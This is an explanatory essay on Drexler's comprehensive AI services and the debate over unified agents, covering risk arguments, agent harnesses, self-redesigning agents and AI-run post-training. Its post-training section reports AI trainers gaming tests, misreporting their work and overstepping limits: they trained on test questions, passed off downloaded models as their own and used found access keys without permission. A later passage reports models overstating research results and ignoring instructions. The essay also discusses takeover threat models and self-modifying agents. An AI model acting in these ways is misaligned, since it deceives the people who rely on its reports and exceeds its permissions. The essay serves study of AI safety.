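Dai acknowledged that the claim about the order of services was a forecast and could be wrong. Dai argued that predicting the order would require a great deal of work on how services depend on one another and on advances in algorithms and computing power. Any forecast of whether CAIS would be safe should therefore have very wide error bars until very late. Dai thought services would be quite unsafe and hard to make safe, whereas agents would be highly unsafe by default but might become safe with enough research, so Dai opposed a push toward services, at least until people understood the situation better. Ngo had originally ended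 *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* by suggesting that researchers look for ways to make CAIS more likely. After reading Dai's comment, Ngo replaced the suggestion with a statement that systems made of bounded parts deserve more study, because they might be safer than the alternatives or more dangerous.

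## The middle position: services delay unified agents but do not replace them

Dai expected somebody to build an agent as soon as the services for it existed, while Drexler expected services to leave little practical reason to build one. Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Peter McCluskey take positions in between. All three expect services to do much difficult work before unified agents arrive, but doubt that services can stay ahead of them.

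### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo accepts that services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. Deep learning might keep succeeding wherever data is plentiful without ever learning to reason generally. For example, a system could study court documents and imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do.

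Ngo objects that Drexler needs services to be both safe and competitive. More powerful services are harder to make safe, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo cited writing the critique as an example of work that is hard to divide. It required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which Ngo formed through conversations and reading and which kept changing during the writing. Ngo could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. A capable system might still have parts, as a brain does, but Ngo expected training to find better parts than people could specify or even understand. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would be one, and we could learn nothing about a system's safety from the label.

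Systems of several language-model agents have a version of this problem. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes a "coordination tax" that arises because the agents have to compress their shared picture of a task into messages to one another. But the agents can also explore several approaches at once and check each other's work, so a group does not always do worse than a single agent.

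Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for all their tasks. If many services need similar faculties, merging them would be cheaper, and cheaper still if the merged system could learn new tasks as quickly as a person does. Developers now do much of this merging from the start by adapting one general model to many jobs. But a model that both translates books and forecasts sales need not pursue any goal that connects the two tasks.

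Humans are the only general intelligence we know of, and they are individuals with open-ended goals. Ngo thought AI might turn out similar, especially if researchers find it through large-scale trial and error, as evolution produced humans. Shah gave more weight to how earlier technologies had developed. Another commenter replied that the outcome of a search depends on the criteria used to select results. Evolution kept organisms that reproduced, while AI researchers keep programs that make money or impress colleagues, and those programs may well be services.

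### The coordinator as the agent

Suppose the publisher buys separate services for forecasting, pricing and purchasing. Something has to decide which services to use, in what order, and what to do when their results conflict. Ngo argued that a coordinator able to do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. Its training would probably have to include very long tasks, so that it learned to carry out complex plans and monitor their progress. If it acquired its own goals during training, it could use all the other services to pursue them, even though each service was still bounded.

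Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, and Shah said this was the right reply. Shah added that people could watch which services the coordinator called for each task and limit the information those services received, but conceded that a coordinator with long-term goals would still be dangerous. So the disagreement is about whether a divided coordinator could compete with an undivided one.

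*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) provides evidence for both sides. The researchers connected a coordinating model to a few specialized helpers and tested the group on factual, scientific and mathematical questions that required tools. Groups of small models could beat much larger single models, even when the large models also had tools, so good organization can make up for size, as Drexler would expect. But performance depended mainly on the coordinator. Letting it reason produced the largest gains, while letting the helpers reason did little or made the results worse. Ability was therefore concentrated in the coordinator, the part that worried Ngo, although a system that answers questions has little occasion to develop long-term goals.

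Ngo also expected competition to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive could no longer improve on one AI system's strategy or another's way of carrying it out, the company would have no reason to keep the executive. It might then merge its systems into one and tell it to maximize shareholder value, which is essentially the publisher's second order. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

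Shah weakly expected people to keep making nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped solve problems such as cancer and global poverty. Shah compared this to driving with Google Maps, where the driver follows almost every instruction but checks that the road is open. Ngo replied that such a person would be more like a board of directors than a chief executive, ready to stop the AI if necessary. Shah thought this was still significant control compared with what people would have over a superintelligent agent.

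### Which threat is larger

Ngo predicted that unified agents, once built, would eventually overtake services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves. An agent with long-term goals has a reason to become more capable, whereas services improve only as far as people tell them to, and Ngo considered people cautious and slow. Shah agreed that this gave agents some advantage but doubted it was large, because people are not especially cautious about AI development they believe to be harmless. Ngo also doubted that tightly constrained parts were anywhere near the best design for self-improvement, but Shah saw no strong argument either way.

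If agents do eventually overtake services, they could be the greater danger even if they are fairly unlikely. Ngo argued that if agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the larger threat as long as the chance that somebody eventually builds them is above 10%. To see why, suppose that services will certainly exist and carry a risk of catastrophe *r*, and that the chance of someone building agents is *p*. Agents then contribute more risk than services when

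*p* × 10*r* > *r*, or *p* > 0.1.

With invented figures of 2% for *r* and 30% for *p*, agents would contribute a risk of 6%, three times that of services.

Ngo concluded, less confidently than in the other arguments, that technical researchers should keep focusing on agents. A larger risk also gives them more to reduce. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, more than the 4.5 removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths.

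Shah accepted that the comparison was literally true but disputed Ngo's conclusions from it. If services came first, researchers could reasonably study services now and later coordinate to prevent agents or control them from outside. Confining an agent or supervising it with another strong system would also be much more likely to work if advanced services already existed. Both of Ngo's inputs could therefore change. Shah added that only one person was then working on services, compared with tens or hundreds working on agents, so someone could want more work on services without thinking them the main danger.

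The factor of ten was a supposition, and Ngo's later post *AGIs as collectives* makes it harder to defend as a general rule. Ngo argues there that whether a group of AI systems is safer than an equally intelligent single system depends mainly on how developers train the group's members. Ngo finds it much less clear which to prefer if both get the same kind of training.

Ngo did not want to rely on the world to coordinate against building agents, because people are generally bad at coordination. It might become even harder if services arrived without doing much harm, because people would probably decide that the warnings about AI had been wrong.

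When Ngo asked how likely it was that the world would have both powerful services and very good coordination, Shah suggested "maybe something like 5%", but called the number completely made up and did not have a concrete enough idea of what would count as either. Most of the other 95% reflected uncertainty about what kind of world to expect, with different worlds requiring different precautions, so Shah was not predicting a 95% chance of disaster.

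### Shah's moving frontier

Shah expects services to come first because a structured system, in which people divide the work among separate parts, can do well with relatively little computing power and data. An integrated system learns the whole task at once, which developers call end-to-end training. It needs more computing power, more data and a larger model, but Shah expects it to do better when it has enough of all three, so integrated systems might later replace services. Computer vision and language processing had already shifted from structured to integrated systems, and robotics seemed to be following.

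The publisher might need three services to translate a chemistry textbook, one to translate the sentences, one to keep technical terms consistent and one to check the formulas. A few years later, a single larger model could translate the whole book better than the three together. The publisher might then be using new services for something harder, such as rewriting the book for the Brazilian school syllabus with new exercises and illustrations. In time, one model would take over that job too.

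In symbols, let *R*(*d*) be the resources that an integrated system needs to beat a structured one on a task of difficulty *d*, and let *A*(*t*) be the resources available at time *t*. Integrated systems lead wherever

*R*(*d*) < *A*(*t*).

Harder tasks require more, so *R* rises with *d*. As *A* grows, integrated systems become the better choice for harder and harder tasks, while structured systems remain better for the hardest tasks that AI can do. Shah expected this pattern to continue until AI was slightly beyond human level, and made no prediction after that.

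Shah's claim applies only to tasks like those in the training data. Shah agreed with Drexler that structured systems handle unfamiliar situations better, and businesses face many of them. The publisher's integrated system might set excellent prices for years and then do badly when a government abolishes textbook subsidies.

An integrated system also need not be a unified agent. Shah separated the question of whether future systems would be opaque and well integrated from whether they would pursue long-term goals. Shah and Drexler disagreed about integration but may have been closer on goals, since Shah found it reasonable to predict that even opaque systems would specialize in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans. Integration can therefore turn three translation services into one without bringing anyone closer to an AI that runs a publishing house on its own initiative.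 Shah still worried that training might produce a system with an internal goal that nobody had chosen.

### Whether broad tasks really divide

Drexler replies that broad ability consists of many tasks with few links between them. In section 17 of the Future of Humanity Institute report, he asks what it would mean to train one system end to end for conversation, driving, AI research and everything else, when each task has its own inputs and standard of success. He also argues that some of the knowledge a task requires is easier to learn outside that task. Children rarely chase balls onto roads but often chase them on playgrounds, so a car that learns only from roads may never learn to expect a child to run after a ball. Drexler would give the car access to a separate component with a thorough understanding of human behavior.

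In emails that Shah posted, Drexler added that skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct connections, and that this is due to the tasks themselves rather than human limitations. Shah suspected that people divide large tasks only because one brain has too little capacity and experience to handle them whole, but did not know how to argue the point further.

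A commenter proposed training one network to play a Mario game and another to translate Greek, connecting their internal layers, and seeing whether training strengthened the connections. If it did, each task would be using something learned for the other. McCluskey suggested looking at driverless cars. He predicted that the main driving software would contain more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was generally right, and fewer if Drexler was wrong about modularity. A quick search for the number found no clear answer.

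Some designs fall between the extremes. Another commenter described a language service that supplies a translator, a keyboard corrector and a text classifier, and learns from the errors of all three. Drexler likewise allowed for services that train together and exchange information in forms people cannot read. Shah worried that each such link would make the services more opaque, until people could no longer tell what information a service lacked or notice when it misbehaved. The services could then remain separate in name but lose most of the safety advantages Drexler claims for them.

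Drexler conceded that large language models had weakened his argument about complexity, and they also make this reply harder to defend. A single network trained mainly to predict text learns some chemistry, Greek and programming. But Drexler notes that developers still combine such networks with other models and tools.

Recent comparisons of single agents and groups also fit Shah's prediction. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of groups shrank as the underlying models improved. Newer models could handle longer texts, remember more and use tools better, so they benefited less from dividing the work. Gao and colleagues proposed a hybrid that passes requests between the two designs, and did not conclude that one should replace the other.

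*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a planner-executor pair much like the one Shah and Dai discussed. Both designs used the same model and tools to do office work in business software. In one program, ERPNext, the pair did better than the single agent on 24 tasks, 13 of them in the hard category, where each goal requires several dependent steps. The benefit shrank with a more capable model. The researchers concluded that the extra structure mostly made up for the model's weaknesses, as one would expect from Shah's frontier.

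These experiments tested ways of organizing language models on bounded tasks. They support Shah's view that better models need less division of labor, but Drexler could accept this view and still expect people to give those models bounded tasks.

### McCluskey's estimates

McCluskey is closer to Drexler than Ngo is, and roughly estimates how long the delay would last. In an essay written after the exchange with Dai, McCluskey expected human-level services to arrive "anywhere from months to a decade" before human-level AI systems become broadly agentic, meaning that their goals cover many areas and long periods. The estimate assumes that the leading developers are at least moderately responsible. A decade might be long enough to build defences, but a few months almost certainly would not be.

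McCluskey reached this view partly by imagining a pizza company. With a few hundred employees, the founder can still control every policy, but supervision takes up most of the working day. With thousands, the founder has to delegate, and the company begins to act somewhat like an agent. An investor with stakes in many companies supervises even less and mostly rewards them for expected profits. McCluskey took this as weak evidence that people will also give AI systems more freedom because supervision takes so much effort, but will put off the riskiest steps until after the systems are superhuman.

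Chess suggests how such a period might end. For about a decade, teams of people and computers fitted Drexler's model fairly well, with the program supplying most of the analysis and the person contributing judgment. Then the programs improved so much that the human partner mostly hurt the team by making mistakes. The same could happen to the publisher's owner, who at first catches errors in the price list but eventually makes it worse with most corrections.

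The analogy is imperfect because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, whereas a business owner also decides what the business is for and can be right to reject a profitable plan. McCluskey recognized that the human chess players were not responsible for keeping the program's goals in line with their own, but expected people to make mistakes in that role too, and to feel pressure to hand it over to an AI system that seemed to share their aims. On this evidence, services are a temporary measure, though they may still delay unified agents by a useful amount of time.

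McCluskey did not fully accept Ngo's claim that parts people can understand will be uncompetitive. Such parts can be easier to repair and build on, and new tools might help people understand more complex ones. However, McCluskey was unwilling to bet that this would keep services under human control competitive, and suggested watching whether developers had to give their systems broad goals to keep up with rivals. That would be a clear sign of high risk and of something wrong with Drexler's model.

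In an earlier review of Drexler's report, McCluskey estimated, from personal judgment rather than calculation, about a 50% chance that services, with a normal degree of vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI.

### Whether a delay is worth having

A commenter on Shah's summary argued that services would be worth promoting even if agents eventually outperformed them. Money and researchers devoted to bounded services would not go to unbounded agents. Services might also weaken the race to be first, because their developers could expect to profit gradually instead of winning everything at once. The resulting delay could be used for safety research.

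The same commenter saw that this could backfire, because funders might lose interest in safety if services seemed harmless, and a superintelligent coordinator of services might make a unified agent much easier to build. Another difficulty is that services and agents can now share a general model. Money that improves the model for translation services also improves it for an agent, so only spending on features peculiar to services diverts effort from agents. Shah thought that even if unified agents were superior, that did not by itself make services a bad strategy, and had no strong opinion about the best strategy.

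Another commenter objected that a company that builds only bounded services makes its own products safer but doesn't stop others from building a superintelligent agent. One answer is that any kind of safe AI needs a head start so that it can stop dangerous AI while the dangerous AI is still weak, and services would have that head start if they really are easier to develop. Shah's answer, which was close to Drexler's plan, was that given a long enough delay, people could use services to control new agents as governments now control most people.

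### Four questions of fact

The positions of Drexler, Dai and the writers between them depend on four matters that evidence could help to settle:

- **Effort:** How much work does it take to turn available services or models into a unified agent?
- **Demand:** Will people want unified agents when services can do the same tasks?
- **Timing:** How long will very capable services exist before a dangerous agent does, and will protective services be ready early in that period?
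- **Restraint:** Can providers and governments stop the people who would still build an agent?

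## How much work it takes to turn available AI into an agent

Wei Dai thought that anyone with good AI services could build an agent by connecting a few of them. Drexler thought that combining so many abilities in one autonomous system would take a lot of work. There was little evidence for either view in 2019, when hardly anyone had tried to build such a system. Programmers have since built many, and several teams have published what they did, what it cost and how well the result worked.

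Turning an available model into an agent can take three levels of work. The simplest is to wrap the model in a harness, a program that may be quite short. If that isn't good enough, the builder can post-train the model, which takes data, computing power and some skill. If no existing model is good enough, somebody has to invent a better training method or build a new general model. The cost rises from a few dollars to hundreds of millions, so whether Dai was right depends on how much of this work a builder can skip.

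### The loop inside a harness

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. The harness turns the returned text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. For the publisher's second order, to run the whole business for profit, it might work like this:

```
read the goal: "run the business and make as much profit as possible"
ask the model for a plan and save it
repeat:
    show the model the goal, the plan and the record of past steps
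    ask the model for the next action
    if the action is "finished", stop
    carry out the action with a tool (email, browser, bank account)
    add the result to the record
    if the result was a surprise, ask the model to revise the plan
```

The model makes every decision, and the rest of the agent does the bookkeeping. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) describes the harnesses of commercial coding agents in much the same way. Those harnesses also handle permissions and compress the record when it grows too long for the model to read.

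The same loop would work for the translation order. The goal would be a German chemistry book, the tools would be a dictionary and a file editor, and the model would end the loop after the last page. With the profit order, the loop would never end, because the job is never finished. So the code for a bounded service can differ from the code for something close to a unified agent by only one sentence in the goal.

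### Why the first attempts failed

People began building agents on GPT-4 almost as soon as OpenAI released it in March 2023. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was a script of under 200 lines. It kept a list of tasks, carried out the first one, asked the model for new tasks based on the result, and sorted the list again. Auto-GPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, also let the model search the web, save files and run code.

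Both programs attracted a lot of attention but finished few long tasks. They repeated steps they had already taken, started subtasks that didn't help, and relied on facts the model had made up. The standard version of GPT-4 could read only several thousand words at once, so it lost access to earlier results. It also had little training in using tools or recovering from its own mistakes.

Even a low error rate is ruinous over many steps. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and that one mistake spoils the whole task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then

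*p*ⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot fix its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so these figures underestimate their success rates, but the calculation helps explain why a loop that was useless with one model became useful with a later one.

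### A hundred lines of Python

Scores on the benchmark SWE-bench rose several-fold while the harness became much smaller. The benchmark consists of real problems that users reported in 12 open-source software projects, and an AI system has to change the code to fix them. In March 2024, the team behind the benchmark scored 12.47% with SWE-agent, a harness they had designed for the purpose. In July 2025, they scored 65% with mini-SWE-agent, which is 100 lines long. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the second test used an easier set of 500 problems that people had screened.

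Most of this performance comes from the model. By 2025 developers were training models specifically for this kind of work, so the harness had fewer weaknesses to make up for. The July test used Claude Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic had reported about 70% with its own unpublished harness. Any extra engineering in that harness apparently added about five points. Clark (2026) noted in *Automating AI Research* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9% by May 2026, close to the highest score that errors in the benchmark allow.

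A poorly matched harness can still waste much of a model's ability. In a harder test that Rank and colleagues ran, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's harness but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Anthropic's harness and OpenCode. A builder who chooses a harness in a hurry might therefore lose more than half of a model's score or none of it, and could check by trying a second free harness.

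SWE-bench problems are also much more limited than the publisher's order. Each involves fixing a particular fault, and a test shows whether the fix worked. No such test exists for a price list or a ten-year plan. A high score is therefore good evidence that a short loop can finish a bounded technical job, but only weak evidence that it can run a company.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, a software engineer who had spent 13 years building a PDF software company, created OpenClaw, an agent with much wider duties, by himself. He made the prototype in an hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). He wanted a personal assistant that could act for him, was annoyed that there wasn't one, and "just prompted it into existence", meaning that an AI coding tool wrote the program from his descriptions.

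OpenClaw runs continuously on the user's own computer, unlike an ordinary chatbot, which responds when prompted. It manages email, controls a web browser and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It stores its memories in plain text files that the user can open.

*OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect*, an investor's newsletter, describes the first version, built in an hour, as little more than Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, connected to WhatsApp. Claude Code could already operate a computer, so Steinberger only had to give it a new way to receive messages. On his blog, steipete, he called the result a "playground project". The version that became famous took about three more months, and by the end he was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers and acting as his own lawyer and security team. Experts warned that such agents make too many errors,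 are vulnerable to malicious software and might go rogue.

For Dai's argument, though, the prototype matters most. Steinberger noticed that the agent solved problems he had never programmed it to handle, such as transcribing a voice message. Drexler had argued that an agent must contain the equivalent of every service it replaces. In a sense OpenClaw does, but Steinberger did not have to build those equivalents because they came with the model.

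### Programs that design agents

Steinberger still had to think of OpenClaw and describe it. For development services to make agents on request, software has to do some of the designing too. In the usual method, which *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes in general form, an AI system writes an agent, tests it on sample problems, saves the design with its score, and uses all the designs and scores saved so far to write the next agent.

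Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, gave this job to GPT-4. They wrote a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handled routine matters such as sending questions to a model. GPT-4 then wrote the part that determined how an agent would go about a problem. It reviewed each design twice before testing, and had up to five chances to fix a program that crashed. After 25 or 30 rounds, the best designs beat every agent that people had designed for comparison:

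| Test | Best hand-designed agent | Best agent from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| Questions from many subjects | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 |
| ARC visual puzzles | 8.0 | 13.7 |

All of these agents ran on GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. One early design had the model write several answers, improve each one and combine the best, and the idea was reused in many later designs. A search cost about $300, or $500 for the puzzles, and required no special hardware. If the publisher used the resulting agent for 10,000 jobs, a $300 search would add three cents per job.

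The gains were smallest in science and the mixed subjects. Hu and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did not know enough to answer the questions, a problem that better organization cannot fix. When they moved one of the puzzle-solving agents from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet without changing its design, its score rose about 35 points, from 12.7% to 48.3%. The best hand-designed agent scored 39.3% on the same model, nine points lower, so the better model improved the score much more than the automated search did.

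These tests involved questions that an agent answers in a single step. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent longer tasks and had it redesign itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead.

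The experiment began with a plain coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for typing commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, favoring high scorers and those with few descendants. Another model read the record of that agent's failures and suggested an improvement. The agent then made the change to its own code. About half of the new agents could still edit code properly, and the system discarded the rest.

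The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench problems and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. Some of the changes were simple repairs to the agent's tools. For example, the original editing tool could only replace a whole file, while later agents could change a few lines. Other changes introduced new ways of working, such as making several attempts and having a model choose the best one.

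One SWE-bench run by Zhang and colleagues took two weeks and cost about $22,000. It produced an agent roughly as good as OpenHands, an open-source agent that human programmers wrote and anyone could download. OpenHands scored 51% on the same problems. Two months later, mini-SWE-agent did better with 100 lines of code and a newer model. Self-redesign was a slow and expensive way to get a harness in 2025. However, a version without self-redesign, in which the original agent made all the changes, reached only 39%.

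A redesigned harness may also lose its value when the model changes. The best SWE-bench agent kept its advantage on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% against the starting agent's 19%. But the Polyglot agent, which the system developed with a weaker model, scored only about one point higher than the starting agent when Zhang and colleagues ran both on stronger models. A customer who expects a better model in six months may prefer to wait for it.

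### Post-training

The short harnesses work because the model has already learned to use tools and stay on task. It learns much of this in post-training, which comes after it has learned to predict text. If AI can also do the post-training, a builder depends less on what the large developers choose to sell.

Rank and colleagues tested this directly. They gave an AI agent a small model that had completed only its first stage of training, and asked the agent to raise the model's score on a test. The agent had internet access and ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. It had to find its own data and choose its own methods, and it could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The researchers paired each of four models with each of seven tests, making 28 jobs.

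In one job, Claude Opus 4.5 was assigned to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It downloaded a collection of coding examples and wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test. Its first training run ran out of time after almost six hours. It cut the data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000, tried again, fixed a missing-file error, and used its remaining time for a larger run. Gemma's score on the test rose from 0 to 37.3%. Anthropic charged $4.62 for Opus, and renting the chip would have cost less than $30.

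The overall results in March 2026 were modest. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The companies that made the models had reached 51.1% with their own post-training. Showing the untrained models a few worked examples gave 18.1%, so the agents could have achieved much of their improvement without any training.

By November the gap had narrowed. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which averages 4.5% before post-training. The best of the general coding agents was GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness:

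| Test | After post-training by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Calling software functions | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Short programs | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the official one. This saves a lot of chip time and specialist work, since official post-training usually takes thousands of hours of chip time and a team of specialists.

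The comparison favors the AI in one respect, because it trained a separate model for each test, while the official version is a single model that also has to handle tasks none of these tests measure. The AI's seven models are more like Drexler's bounded services than like a unified agent, which would need all of the abilities together.

Calling software functions is the skill in the table closest to an agent's work, because every use of a tool requires it. In March, AI agents had already beaten the official versions of two other small models at this, with 89% against 67% and 91% against 84%. But the test checks one call at a time, and an agent running a business would have to make thousands in a sensible order. The AI trainers also do best when they can quickly measure whether a change helped, and the publisher would have to wait years to measure its ten-year profit. A builder could instead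 train the model in a simulated business, though the model might learn the quirks of the simulation.

Some of the AI trainers also cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a downloaded model as their own, or using access keys they found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another model to check for broken rules and gave no credit for the runs it caught. A customer who can't check the work might pay for a new model and receive a copy of an existing one.

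Other teams are improving the process itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised scores by giving the AI trainer more structure. One of them, AutoTrainess, has separate stages for planning, preparing data, training, evaluation and record-keeping, much like the visible stages of development in Drexler's model. Another, DataMaster, keeps a branching record of the data it has tried, so later attempts can reuse what worked. RSI-Dojo produces many practice jobs, so developers can train a model to do post-training well with less outside help. If that works, the model will supply the structure that the harness now provides, as happened with coding agents.

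Large developers have gone further with their own models. The Decoder, a news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a prompt that left much of the job unspecified. OpenAI had advantages an outside builder would lack, including its own data, tools and chips.

### New methods and new general models

Post-training agents mostly apply published techniques. A development service might have to invent new ones to build an agent beyond the reach of current models. The evidence from 2026 is much less favorable about AI's ability to invent techniques than about its ability to apply them.

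*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen the paper introducing the method to find one that worked as well. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results.

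The test covers only one invention, and the models might have done better on a different one. The test is also hard to repeat, because later models may learn about a published method in training. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, though neither fully matched it.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They had an agent investigate the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never really changed their approach afterward. They also ignored plain instructions about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how much to write. A second model in a different harness failed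 in the same ways.

Those weaknesses would matter outside research too. An agent that settles for an easier goal on the first day and disregards its instructions would manage a publishing house poorly. It would also be less dangerous than the agent Dai had in mind, at least if it meant to do harm.

Competitions to train a neural network as quickly as possible suggest that the hard part is inventing new methods. In one, a new optimizer called Muon, developed by a human researcher, cut training time by 21%. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their progress by slightly shortening the training schedule, though the later Claude Fable 5 improved on the best existing entry. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar exercise without internet access so that the models could not copy earlier entries. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they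 ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported a broader test, in which five models fell short of the target on 25 research challenges. The agents had 12 hours for each challenge and access to H100 chips. They had to design their own experiments and decide how to measure success, which the post-training benchmark had done for them.

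Results from inside the laboratories look better, partly because people have already divided the work into tasks. According to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, its agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks in March and twice that share in October. Anthropic claimed, according to The Decoder, that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research. If the claim is right, AI already does more than carry out orders. But that percentage counts choosing a new method the same as choosing the next small experiment, and Anthropic said its model's strength was incremental work between major changes of approach.

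These failures may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. For now, a customer can expect an AI system to deliver a harness or a modest piece of post-training, but nobody has shown that one can deliver a new training method, let alone a new general model.

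### Who paid for the model

A harness is cheap to build because the expensive part, training the general model, has already been done. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Steinberger's hour and Hu's $300 don't include spending of that kind. Neither project would have existed if Steinberger and Hu had needed to build the general model first.

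This might seem to rescue Drexler's claim that agents are no simpler than services. An agent does depend on an enormous amount of work, and most of it goes into abilities that services need as well. But Dai was asking how much more work an agent takes once the services exist. Let *G* be the cost of the general model, *P* the cost of any further post-training and *H* the cost of the harness. The whole agent costs

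*G* + *P* + *H*,

but companies will pay *G* anyway, in order to sell translation, programming and everything else. The additional cost of the agent is *P* + *H*, and for many purposes the developer has already done the post-training too. That leaves *H*, which might be an afternoon's work.

Within a few weeks, the publisher would probably spend more on running its agent than it spent on building it. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, which would come to $876,000 over a full year, though the publisher's agent might need much less. Building an agent is also cheap only for someone who has access to a suitable model. Builders depend on the company that runs the model unless they download an open-weight one.

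Dai was therefore right about the assembly, but assembly adds little to what the model can do. BabyAGI and mini-SWE-agent are similar in size and use much the same loop, yet BabyAGI failed at long tasks and mini-SWE-agent repaired most of the software faults it was given. If today's models can't be trusted with a ten-year plan, a better harness probably won't change that, and the builder will have to wait for a better model. Building the agent could then take only days.

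### How close these systems come to Drexler's AGI agent

Drexler's strict definition requires a single opaque system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. None of these systems fits that definition, though each part of it now describes some existing system.

OpenClaw acts in the world, and the model inside it is opaque. But Steinberger designed it to use models that other companies train, its memories are readable files, and its goals are whatever its user asks for. It comes closer to the looser kind of unified agent, because it has broad abilities and works without waiting for each instruction. The main thing it lacks is a long-term goal, which a user could supply in a message.

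The Darwin Gödel Machine modified itself by rewriting the code around its model, but not the model itself. It could not change the procedure that chose which agents to develop. Every change was in ordinary code, and the archive recorded which version came from which, so a person could trace the whole development. Its only purpose was to score higher on coding tests, and Zhang and colleagues ran it in an isolated environment with time limits. This is closer to the development in visible stages that Drexler described than to the sealed machine he warned about.

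Other systems go further in some ways. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a design partly by how well its descendants perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the more recent Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to make changes.

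The remaining step is for a system to retrain the model it runs on. Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because of the computing power it would take. GPT-5.6 Sol has post-trained a smaller model, and RSI-Dojo trains models to be better at post-training. Someone could combine these abilities and let an agent train its own replacement. This would be far more expensive than writing a harness, and a builder who only wanted an agent to run a business would not need to do it.

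## Whether people want unified agents when services can do the same tasks

People can now turn an existing model into an agent in an afternoon, so Drexler's case depends more on his claim that agents offer "no compelling value". He argued that if services can do everything an agent does, customers have no practical reason to order one. Yet by late 2026 two large companies were offering assistants that run all day and start work without being asked, and millions of people had signed up. Whether this contradicts Drexler depends on what those people wanted and how much of it bounded services could have given them.

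### Why a tool might lose to an agent

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology and statistics, argued against Drexler's premise before Drexler's report came out. He wrote *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* partly in reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Gwern calls such a system a tool AI, as opposed to an agent AI, which would carry out the action itself.

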